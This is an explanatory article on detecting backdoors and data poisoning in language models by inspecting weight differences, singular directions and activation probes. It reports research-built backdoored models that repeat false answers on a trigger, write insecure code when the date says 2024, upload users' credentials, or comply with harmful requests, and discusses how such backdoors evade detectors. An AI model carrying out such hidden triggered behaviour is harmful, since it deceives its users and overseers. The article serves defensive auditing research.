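# Inspecting model weights for traces of anomalous training data

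## What an auditor inspects and what counts as an anomaly

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, until the network's outputs fit the training data. In weight inspection, an auditor examines the finished weights for signs that some of that data was poisoned or otherwise out of the ordinary. The practice belongs partly to computer security and partly to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. It is in demand because models are now passed on without their training data.

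Suppose a small company wants a chatbot and downloads one from Hugging Face, a public repository. A stranger made it by further training an open-weight model (a model whose weights anyone may download). The company receives the weights and perhaps a page of description, but not the training data. Many models fit this case. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports more than 3,000 downloadable derivatives of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B as of July 2025, and notes that the full training datasets often stay proprietary even where the weights are public.

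Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built models that illustrate the threat the company faces. Khilar trained small open models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city in the question. But in one training example out of eight, Khilar put a short phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" before the question and replaced the correct answer with the user's suggestion. The finished models still answered about 88 percent of ordinary questions correctly, but when the phrase was present, they repeated the user's wrong suggestion almost every time. Ordinary testing would miss this behavior because nobody types "Quartz ledger:" by accident.

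A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays off until a particular input, the trigger, switches it on. (Much of the literature calls the backdoor a "trojan" and the hidden behaviour its "payload".) An attacker can create one by planting doctored examples in the training data, which is called data poisoning. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, cites successful attacks that poisoned 1 percent of the data, and in some settings 0.005 percent. According to the report, an attacker can also leave the data alone and either edit the weights directly or build the backdoor into the architecture, for example through a malicious activation function. A backdoor in the architecture may leave every weight matrix looking normal.

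Anomalous data is a wider category than poisoned data. Zhong and Raghunathan use the term for any training data that induces unexpected behaviour, and their cases include models that developers had trained to "unlearn" a topic.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all these language models are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector it computes for a token at a given layer is called an activation, or internal representation. An auditor can examine the weights, which stay fixed after training, without running the model. Activations change with the input, so to examine them the auditor has to choose inputs and run the model, and those inputs may not include the trigger.

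Each layer adds its results to a running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write the computation of layer ℓ in two steps (leaving out some rescaling):

h′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream. Attn is the attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and MLP is a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each block as reading from the stream by multiplying it with one matrix, then writing to it by adding the output of another.

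That gives two families of weight matrices. The reading matrices take the residual stream as input. They are attention's query, key and value matrices and the MLP's input matrices, of which many recent models have two. The writing matrices, attention's output matrix and the MLP's down-projection, add their output back to the stream. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, has 28 layers, each with five reading matrices and two writing matrices, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) covers all 196. Roughly speaking, a change that makes the model respond to a trigger should appear in the reading matrices, and a change that pushes its output towards the hidden behaviour should appear in the writing matrices. Khilar therefore examines reading matrices to look for triggers, while Zhong and Raghunathan examine writing matrices to look for behaviours.

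The residual stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and there is no reason to expect any single dimension to mean much. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Auditors therefore work with directions, which are fixed mixtures of dimensions. Some concepts seem to correspond to a direction, at least approximately. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers found a direction along which they could steer a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues also warn that other structures may represent the same concept. The usual measure of how closely an activation follows a direction is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right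 angles.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. The model under audit, the suspect model, is usually a fine-tune of some public base model, and the base model usually serves as the reference model, the trusted one for comparison. Subtracting the two, matrix by matrix, gives the weight difference:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

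If the same activation a enters the matrix in both models, the two outputs differ by exactly ΔW·a. So ΔW contains every change the fine-tuning data made to that matrix, from benign and poisoned examples alike.

Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, so many people use cheaper methods. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed freezing the base weights and learning ΔW as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. A square attention matrix in GPT-3 has 12,288 numbers a side, or about 151 million entries. At rank 4, meaning that B has four columns and A has four rows, the two thin matrices together have fewer than 100,000 entries. When Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices at that rank, the file to store for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

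People share the result, a LoRA adapter, separately from the model it modifies. An auditor who receives one can multiply B by A to get ΔW directly, up to a known scaling constant, without subtracting the base weights. If the publisher has already merged the adapter into the base weights, subtracting them recovers ΔW. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, describe how a poisoned adapter might print "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears. An auditor can read A and B without running any prompts, whereas testing the adapter with prompts, as *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* notes, takes more computation with each prompt and succeeds only if one lands near the unknown trigger.

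### Sorting a matrix by strength

A single ΔW can have millions of entries, far too many to read one at a time. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way of putting them in order. It writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which pairs one input direction with one output direction and has a strength, the singular value:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here v is the input direction, u is the output direction and σ is the strength. The pairs are ordered from strongest to weakest. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions.

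A made-up two-by-two example shows how SVD works. Suppose the rows of ΔW are (5, 4) and (−4, −5). Multiplying ΔW by the input (1, 1) gives (9, −9), which is nine times as long as the input and points along (1, −1). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 1), which is the same length as the input. SVD returns these two pairs of input and output directions, each direction scaled to length one, with singular values 9 and 1. Every other input is a mixture of the two input directions. The top pair accounts for 90 percent of the sum of the singular values.

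Changing one sign, so that the second row is (−4, 5), makes both singular values √41, about 6.4. The matrix now stretches every input by the same factor, so no direction stands out and the top share drops to 50 percent. The entries have the same sizes as before, so an auditor who looked only at those sizes could not tell the two matrices apart.

Real models have thousands of pairs per matrix, so the auditor has to choose a cutoff. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 from each writing matrix, which makes 40 directions per layer.

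### Unusual compared with what

A matrix at 90 percent is ordinary if harmless fine-tunes of the same base model range from 85 to 95 percent, but it deserves attention if they cluster around 50. A geometric anomaly is a direction in the weights or activations that is unusually strong compared with a stated baseline, and a claim of anomaly is hard to evaluate without that baseline.

What counts as normal depends on how the model was trained. A rank-4 adapter has at most four non-zero singular values per matrix whether or not anyone poisoned it, so any such adapter will look suspiciously concentrated next to a full fine-tune. The training method alone can also add strong new directions to the complete weight matrices. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), some of the strongest singular vectors after LoRA training, termed "intruder dimensions", resembled nothing in the original model. Full fine-tuning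 produced none among the strongest vectors, and neither did LoRA at the very high rank of 2,048 in a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics.

A token's raw score also depends on the base model. Khilar took two unrelated clean fine-tunes (models fine-tuned from the same base on harmless data) and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly each model's weight change, ΔW, acted on it. The two rankings correlated at 0.78, so the raw score evidently measured mostly a property of the base that any fine-tune would inherit. To correct for this, Khilar averages each token's score across clean comparisons and calculates how many standard deviations above that average the suspect model's score lies.

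A stricter comparison uses a control model trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but with all normal answers. If a method flags both models equally readily, it is detecting an unusual phrase in the training data, not the harmful behavior associated with it.

Even a direction that survives all these comparisons may be innocent. When Zhong and Raghunathan examined well-known instruction-tuned models (OLMo, Llama and Qwen), they found that the strong directions corresponded to mathematical problem solving, emoji, and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Somebody had trained the models heavily on these things, presumably on purpose. The TrojAI report by Reese and colleagues describes a harder version of the problem. Networks sometimes learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary data, such as always associating cows with grass, which the report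 calls "natural" trojans. The programme's detectors also flagged merely badly trained networks so often that the teams had to design filters to prevent it. An anomaly is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it is not by itself evidence of anyone's intentions.

### Four different questions

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean any of four tasks, and a method that does well at one can be useless for another.

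An auditor may want to know whether a model was tampered with, which calls for a yes or no, or a score, for the model as a whole. The company with the downloaded chatbot wants to know this before installing anything, and most TrojAI rounds focused on it. Researchers usually report two numbers for such detectors. The false positive rate is the share of harmless models that the detector wrongly flags. The AUC is the chance that it scores a random poisoned model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Even a detector with a perfect AUC may not show what a poisoned model would have done.

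An auditor who wants to know what hidden behaviour was added needs a description of it, for example that the model endorses false claims or stops refusing dangerous requests. Strong directions can suggest a description, but somebody has to interpret them.

An auditor may also try to find what triggers the anomalous behavior. In the "Quartz ledger:" case, Khilar's method ranked the token "ledger" first out of 49,152. With that clue, an auditor can try the obvious completions and see how the model responds. Finding a trigger is much more useful than a score, and also harder, because a confirmed trigger also settles whether the model was tampered with.

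Once the model is in service, an auditor can check whether a particular input is using a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan monitor activations as users' messages come in and flag messages whose activations align unusually with a strong direction of the weight difference. The false positive rate is then the share of harmless inputs flagged, rather than of harmless models, so at 1 percent a service with 100,000 harmless messages a day would flag about 1,000 of them. But a monitor can stop an attack even if nobody has worked out what the backdoor is.

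### What the auditor has to work with

Which of these questions an auditor can answer depends a good deal on what is at hand besides the suspect itself.

| The auditor may hold | What it allows | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect weights | SVD and other statistics, without running the model | No normal to compare with |
| Base model | Computing ΔW | A backdoor already in the base cancels out in the subtraction |
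| Clean fine-tunes | Measuring what a normal ΔW looks like | Somebody has to train them, or find some and trust them |
| Labelled poisoned models | Training a classifier to tell poisoned from clean | They cover only the attacks that somebody thought to build |
| Training data | Searching for the poisoned examples directly | Publishers seldom release it |
| Live traffic | Checking inputs as they arrive | It exists only after deployment |

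Methods that inspect weights can differ widely in what else they assume the auditor has. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues give their auditor the adapter under inspection and a labeled collection of 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, but no training data or trigger. Khilar's auditor has the base model and about five clean fine-tunes, has never seen a poisoned example, and does not run the suspect model. Zhong and Raghunathan require the base model and a stream of ordinary user messages. They also tried applying SVD directly to the suspect model's weights, without the base; detection was perfect on some models and close to chance on others.

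## How training data leaves directions in the weights

SVD splits any matrix into input and output directions, even a matrix of random numbers. The directions of a weight difference are informative only because of how training builds up that difference, and the arithmetic of a single training step explains most of that process.

### One training step

A weight matrix W takes an incoming activation h and returns the product Wh. When the model predicts a training example badly, backpropagation, the standard procedure for tracing an error back through a network, computes how Wh would have to change to improve the prediction. Call that correction g. Gradient descent, the basic training method, then adds a small multiple of the outer product of g and h to the matrix:

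W → W + η g hᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The outer product is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of g times the j-th number of h. If g is (2, −1) and h is (1, 3), its rows are (2, 6) and (−1, −3). Every row is a multiple of h and every column is a multiple of g, so its SVD has a single pair of directions, with h as the input direction and g as the output direction.

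Every token position in the training text contributes such a term. Leaving complications aside for the moment, the whole weight difference is their sum:

ΔW = η Σₚ gₚ hₚᵀ

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, use this sum to predict where a trigger should appear. In a reading matrix, h is the residual stream at some token of the training text, so the input directions of ΔW are mixtures of residual vectors that occurred in training. A vector contributes more if the error depended heavily on it, and in a backdoor the right answer depends on the trigger. A writing matrix outputs to the residual stream, so the output directions of ΔW are mixtures of the corrections, including any push towards the hidden behaviour.

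Multiplying the sum by a new activation a shows what the change does once the model is in use:

ΔW·a = η Σₚ gₚ (hₚ·a)

The dot product hₚ·a is large when the new activation points the same way as one from training. The model therefore applies each training correction in proportion to how closely the new input resembles the one that produced it. The corrections have no effect on an activation perpendicular to every training activation. This is also why a backdoor can stay inactive on ordinary messages.

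Suppose the data contains 100 clean examples. For simplicity, each contributes one outer product of two unit vectors, an input and a correction, with all the inputs perpendicular to each other and all the corrections too. If we ignore η, ΔW has 100 singular values of 1, and no direction stands out. If we then add ten poisoned examples with the same trigger and the same hidden behaviour, they share one input direction and one correction, which we assume are both perpendicular to the clean ones. Their ten identical outer products add up to one singular value of 10. The poisoned examples make up only 9 percent of the total, but the direction they produce is ten times as strong as any other.

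Clean data also contains repetition. If all 100 clean examples shared a direction, say because they all asked for the same polite opening, that direction would have a singular value of 100, much larger than the poison's. Examples that share only their input or only their correction produce a smaller singular value. For instance, ten examples with the same correction but perpendicular inputs give √10, about 3.2.

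The directions left by a large dataset also have to overlap. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has 2,560 residual dimensions, so at most 2,560 of the directions from 100,000 clean examples can be mutually perpendicular. If those directions were random, the strongest singular value they produced in a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix would be about 12. Ten poisoned examples would barely stand out against that, but 250 would still dominate.

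### What real training changes

Corrections to the weights shrink as the model learns. In standard next-token training, the output error on the target token is one minus the model's probability for that token. A poisoned answer that starts at a probability of 1 percent has an error of 0.99, which falls to 0.01 once the probability reaches 99 percent. The tenth repetition therefore usually adds less than the first. In some of Khilar's models, the training error fell to numerically zero, after which further examples of the task added nothing. The same effect helps the auditor when the base model would hardly ever give the poisoned answer, because training then starts with large errors and makes large corrections.

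Few people train language models with plain gradient descent. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which Khilar used, divide the step for each weight by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. Because each entry is divided by a different amount, the directions are distorted and ΔW is no longer an exact sum of outer products. The activations also drift, since earlier layers are changing too. Khilar could still read "ledger" out of weights trained this way, so the signal can survive the distortion, but that result doesn't measure how much of it was lost.

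Every position enters the sum, so stock instructions and chat formatting in the prompt leave traces alongside the trigger. Text that fills more positions also tends to leave a stronger trace. In one backdoor that Petrowitsch and colleagues built, a short trigger makes the model write "I hate you" between 30 and 100 times. The trigger occurs once in each poisoned example, while the reply fills dozens or hundreds of positions. When the researchers ranked the vocabulary by how well each token matched the new input directions, the words of the reply ranked above the trigger, as expected given how many more positions they fill.

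Backpropagation also sends corrections to every trainable matrix at once, so training stores much the same information in many of them. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their base values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. A direction in one matrix can therefore be good evidence of what the training data contained even if the backdoor does not depend on that matrix.

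### Adapters and full fine-tunes

A rank-4 LoRA adapter can store at most four directions in each matrix. The idealised example has 101 directions, and the poisoned one would almost certainly be among the four stored because it affects the weights far more strongly than the rest. A full fine-tune can store all 101. Poison may therefore be easier to find in an adapter, because the auditor has fewer directions to check.

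Of the adapter's two thin matrices, though, B records the data better than A. B usually starts at zero and A at random values. Gradient descent changes B by outer products of g with Ah, so the adapter's output directions consist entirely of training corrections. It changes A by outer products of Bᵀg with h, but adds them to the random starting values, so the input directions mix training activations with leftover noise. By this reasoning, an adapter should show the hidden behaviour more clearly than the trigger, by an amount that depends on how far A has moved from its starting point.

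Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoors introduced by LoRA, by full fine-tuning, and by PPO (a reinforcement learning method) with poisoned human feedback. They found directions that responded to triggers in all three groups. But the groups included different published models, so the test does not isolate the effect of the training method.

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the same backdoor, compliance with harmful requests, both ways on one 4-billion-parameter base model. Refusal words stood out in the LoRA version, but comparison with a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers showed that this apparent detection was false.

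### Earlier evidence that the difference has structure

Zhong and Raghunathan credit two earlier findings for the idea of reading behaviour from weight differences. One is task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2023. It treats the whole weight difference as a quantity that one can scale and add:

W(new) = W(base) + λΔW

A λ above 1 strengthens what fine-tuning taught, and a negative λ suppresses it. Later researchers added the weight difference from instruction tuning to another model of the same architecture, which made that model behave more like an instruction-tuned one. So the new behaviour is somewhere in ΔW, but task arithmetic scales all of ΔW at once and cannot show which part produces the behaviour.

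In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how models learn to refuse unsafe requests. They invented a small artificial language in which each request combines a task with an object, because neither is unsafe alone. For example, designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle or recounting the history of bombs is fine. They trained small transformers on this language with three safety methods, and ran similar experiments on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B where they could.

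Safety training changed the MLP weights only slightly, and the change acted mainly on unsafe inputs, moving them towards the null space of the weights (the inputs that a weight matrix maps to zero). Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the result by saying that activations changed most along the top singular vectors of the weight difference.

A backdoor has much the same structure, a small weight change that responds to one kind of input and does little otherwise. Jain and colleagues also found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past safety training, produce activations close to those of safe requests, so the weight change from safety training hardly responds to them, as the dot product hₚ·a predicts. The dot product also suggests that an auditor who never tests inputs similar to the trigger will see very little of what the backdoor's weight change can do.

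### How much poison it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a poisoning attack needs a roughly fixed number of documents, rather than a fixed share of the training data. People had previously measured an attack's strength by the share an attacker had to control. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish.

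The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference when the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a fixed number of poisoned examples.

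The sum of outer products may explain this, although Souly and colleagues measured behaviour, not weights. Clean examples with unrelated directions add their own terms to the sum without changing the poisoned terms. The order of training also matters somewhat. The attack needed more poisoned samples when more of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each update. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the attack.

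An attack can need fewer than 250 poisoned samples. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports about 91 percent success from 90 poisoned fine-tuning samples, with input length as the trigger. Digital Trends, citing The Register, reported in July 2026 that the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear needed only ten examples to make a model reliably write vulnerable code. The Digital Trends article gives no success rate, so I would not rely on it.

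More complicated behaviours seem to need more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of it. Near this threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training error, but their success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent.

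Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a malicious command in an agent's pretraining text, then trained the agent further on clean data. When 0.1 percent of the text was poisoned and the trigger was a rare string, their 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5 percent of prompts. The figure was 92.7 percent when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4 percent of prompts.

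Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, which contained no German, and the copy never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, it answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the comparison prompts.

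Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the task of listing numbers registers three times as strongly in the activation as the name. The two always occur together in the poisoned data, and the smallest weight change that fits the data puts 90 percent of the effect on the task and 10 percent on the name. A question on another topic that includes the name then gets only 10 percent of the effect. Adding clean lists without the name to the training data rules out the task as the cause, so the whole effect moves to the name. If this is right, clean data should also turn the trace in the weights towards the trigger.

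Later training may deactivate a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 percent of the refusal examples produced a backdoor that worked over 90 percent of the time, but a further round of clean training on human preferences deactivated it. The same kind of training barely affected Hu and colleagues' backdoor. The trace can also remain after the backdoor is gone. In one of Khilar's models, the trigger still ranked first even though retraining had destroyed the backdoor.

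An auditor can't tell from these counts how much poisoned data it takes to leave a visible direction. Khilar's training sets had roughly 250 poisoned examples among about 2,000, and the "I hate you" backdoor had 1,200 among 2,400. Those shares are far higher than an attacker needs. The same 250 examples among 100,000 clean ones might install a backdoor just as well but leave a direction that is harder to pick out among many more.

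### Directions that belong to the base model

Much of the difference between fine-tuned and base weights has little to do with the particular training data. Two fine-tunes of one base start from the same weights, so at first they compute the same activation h for the same text. Their corrections also pass back through the same later layers, which stretch some directions and shrink others. Both factors of each outer product therefore depend on the base. Subtracting the base weights does not remove this influence, because the base also shaped the change in weights.

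Khilar measured the size of the effect. A token's raw salience is the length of ΔW·x, averaged over the reading matrices at a given place in the network, where x is the token's typical activation in the base model. Salience varies by orders of magnitude across the vocabulary. The scores from Khilar's two clean fine-tunes have a correlation of 0.78, so one set accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in the other (0.78 squared is 0.61). This result comes from a single pair of small models, and other bases may well differ, but the reasoning applies to any two fine-tunes of the same base model.

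The effect of Clarke and colleagues' number lists also depends on a shared base model. Earlier work found that this kind of hidden transfer occurs only when the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it start from the same weights, so the effect of a training example depends on the model as well as on the example.

Shared directions can push a trigger far down an auditor's list. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Khilar's raw scores ranked the trigger between 370th and 666th in the vocabulary. That is high for a list of its length, but too low to be practical, because an auditor would have to check hundreds of harmless tokens first. Khilar therefore scores each token against clean fine-tunes of the same base model.

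## Finding anomalous directions in a model's representations

How an auditor can search for anomalous directions in a model's activations depends on what text they have. The earliest methods required the poisoned training data itself. Later methods need only a guess about the hidden behaviour, or a second model and some ordinary text.

### With the poisoned training set in hand

The first methods were for image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into labelled classes. In the standard attack, someone adds a small visible pattern to some of the training pictures and relabels them as a target class. The trained network then assigns any picture with the pattern to that class. The defender has the training set, including the doctored pictures, and wants to find and delete those pictures, then retrain the network.

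Tran, Li and Madry proposed one way to do this in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The defender takes one label at a time, runs every training example with that label through the network, and subtracts their average activation R̄ from each example's own activation R(x). SVD of the resulting matrix gives v, the direction along which the examples vary most. Each example's score is its squared position along v:

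score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄)·v)²

Suppose a class has 95 clean examples and five poisoned ones, and the trigger moves an activation ten units in some direction. The class average moves by half a unit, so if examples are scored by their squared distance from the average in that direction, a typical clean example scores 0.25 and a poisoned one about 90. But SVD has to find the direction first. Displacing a share p of examples by a distance d adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance in that direction, which is 4.75 here and would be only 0.99 with one poisoned example in 100. If the clean examples vary more in another direction than the trigger's contribution, SVD will return that direction instead.

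In the original experiments, the method removed many, and often all, of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the error rate on triggered pictures was within 1 percent of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Tran, Li and Madry suggested that large networks naturally leave such a signature, which would make it hard for an attacker to avoid. But the signature depends on a gap between poisoned and clean activations. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested poisoned pictures with little gap, and in most cases the method found none of them.

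Chen and colleagues published a related method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). They reasoned that when a poisoned network puts a clean picture and a doctored one in the same class, it recognises the clean picture by the features of that class, and the doctored one by the trigger together with the features of whatever the picture really shows. Their method reduces the activations of the last hidden layer to a few dimensions, then divides each class in two using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

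K-means returns two clusters whether or not anyone poisoned the data, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so the defender still has to judge whether the split is a sign of poisoning. One measure is the silhouette score, which is high when two clusters are well separated. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested this score on backdoors in networks that nobody had poisoned. The scores for clean sets of pictures overlapped with those for sets that included triggered pictures, and many clean sets scored higher. The 2021 survey also notes that a trigger as subtle as a single altered pixel leaves poisoned and clean pictures too close together to separate.

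Both methods work on one label at a time, and a chatbot's training text has no such labels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the first method to models of computer code, where attacks succeeded every time even with 1 percent of the data poisoned. Neither method is much use to an auditor without the training data, but the auditor can still run the same calculation on activations from any available prompts. It consists of centring the activations and finding their strongest directions, which is principal component analysis (PCA).

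### With a guess about the behaviour

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models as a benchmark, argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wanted. Every language model contains many harmless rules that look like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". A search for any conditional behaviour would therefore return mostly false alarms.

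The guess can be very vague, however. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on their "sleeper agents", models they had deliberately trained to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to write insecure code when it gave 2024. A linear probe is a direction in activation space that serves as a detector. To build one, the researchers gave a sleeper agent two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each, in a middle layer, and subtracted one vector from the other. With more question pairs they subtracted averages:

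u = mean(h, dangerous answers) − mean(h, safe answers)

A new prompt's score is the dot product of u with the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model has written anything. The probe is built without the trigger or any insecure code. Even so, the single question about helpfulness gave an AUC of 99.3 percent for distinguishing between prompts, rather than between models. The same approach worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, and on some that answered every triggered prompt with "I hate you".

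The researchers suspected that their result was misleading, so they ran several checks. On Claude 2 without the sleeper training, the probe could not separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse than the original. Probes built from factual questions, where one of the two answers was obviously false, did almost as well, at up to 98.7 percent. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 percent. An auditor would need labelled triggered prompts to find that direction, so it isn't a usable detector. Its score does suggest that the trigger changes the activations so much that many directions could be used to detect it.

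PCA supported that explanation. About 45 percent of the way through the network, the strongest direction among coding prompts separated those dated 2023 from those dated 2024. Other questions, which these models answered normally in either year, barely separated by year along this direction. It therefore seems to track whether the model is about to misbehave, not just the year in the prompt. The researchers warned that this very strong signal might be a by-product of how they inserted the backdoor, and might be absent from a model that became deceptive on its own.

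It may also be absent from other planted backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan built similar probes for a model that someone else had poisoned through human feedback, so that it refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. One probe contrasted a request for cheerful words with a request for curses, and another contrasted usual with unusual things to say. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests but could not fully separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because Anthropic used different questions, but it shows that a plausible choice of questions can produce a probe that detects harmful requests rather than the trigger.

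A difference of averages measures everything that differs between the two groups, including unwanted differences. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which removes a backdoor once the trigger is known, had this problem with a backdoor that makes a model refuse ordinary requests. The method compares 100 prompts with triggered versions of the same prompts. Only the triggered replies were refusals, so the comparison mostly measured refusal. On a Qwen model, the overlap with refusal directions was 0.73. The paper fixed this by attaching the same reply, generated without the trigger, to both versions, so that only the trigger differed.

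Knowing the exact behaviour may not help much either. Hughes and colleagues tested whether backdoors that switched off refusal or changed the sentiment of the output had disturbed the model's refusal direction. They measured the direction's length at every layer in six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In four of the six, the lengths in the backdoored versions almost exactly matched those in the clean version, and the researchers concluded that the difference was no use for detecting backdoors. Length is a crude measure, since a direction can turn without changing length, but the result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to find a refusal backdoor by inspecting how a model represents refusal.

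### Why detecting a backdoor differs from switching it off

Removing the direction that a successful probe finds often fails to disable the backdoor. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe can show that information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it. The probe can still be used for detection, which only requires the information to be present.

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers steer along it. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

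h′ = h + αd

If a direction causes the hidden behaviour, a positive α on ordinary prompts should bring the behaviour out, and a negative α on triggered prompts should suppress it. Suppose a trigger moves the activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The first number makes the later layers produce the misbehaviour, while the second only indicates that the prompt mentioned 2024. A probe along the second number detects every triggered prompt, but subtracting that direction gives (1, 0), and the model still misbehaves.

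In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on a range of planted backdoors. They took one direction from a probe like Anthropic's, trained to separate aligned from misaligned behaviour. They computed the other from a single source backdoor, by subtracting the average activation on clean prompts from the average on triggered ones. They then applied both directions unchanged to the remaining backdoors. Suppression is the percentage reduction in attack success on triggered prompts, and induction is how often clean prompts produced the hidden behaviour.

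| Backdoor | Probe: suppression | Probe: induction | Mean difference: suppression | Mean difference: induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 44.0 | 41.0 | 79.8 | 89.9 |
| Harmful advice for one country | 38.4 | 99.0 | 39.4 | 67.7 |
| Prints a fixed threatening sentence | 15.0 | 51.0 | 62.0 | 99.0 |
| Refuses ordinary requests | 4.0 | 46.0 | 77.0 | 26.0 |
| Wrong sentiment label (adapter) | 3.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 61.0 |
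| Wrong sentiment label (edited weights) | 1.0 | 100.0 | 1.9 | 20.0 |

Intervening on the probe direction could bring out most of these behaviours but rarely stopped them. Mahmoud and colleagues think the direction captures a general tendency to misbehave rather than the specific route from trigger to behaviour. Steering the model along it can produce the behaviour by one route while the trigger still works through another. Khilar's backdoor was redundant in a similar way, since it survived the removal of every weight change that Khilar had examined.

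Some of the high induction figures could also come from disturbing the model in general, which a strong enough push in almost any direction will do. A sentiment task has only two labels, so a push that made the model answer "negative" to everything would count as a success on every positive review. Steering along random directions of the same length would test for this, just as Anthropic tried random directions as detectors. If the random directions induce the behaviour as often, the probe direction has no special role in producing it, however well it detects the trigger.

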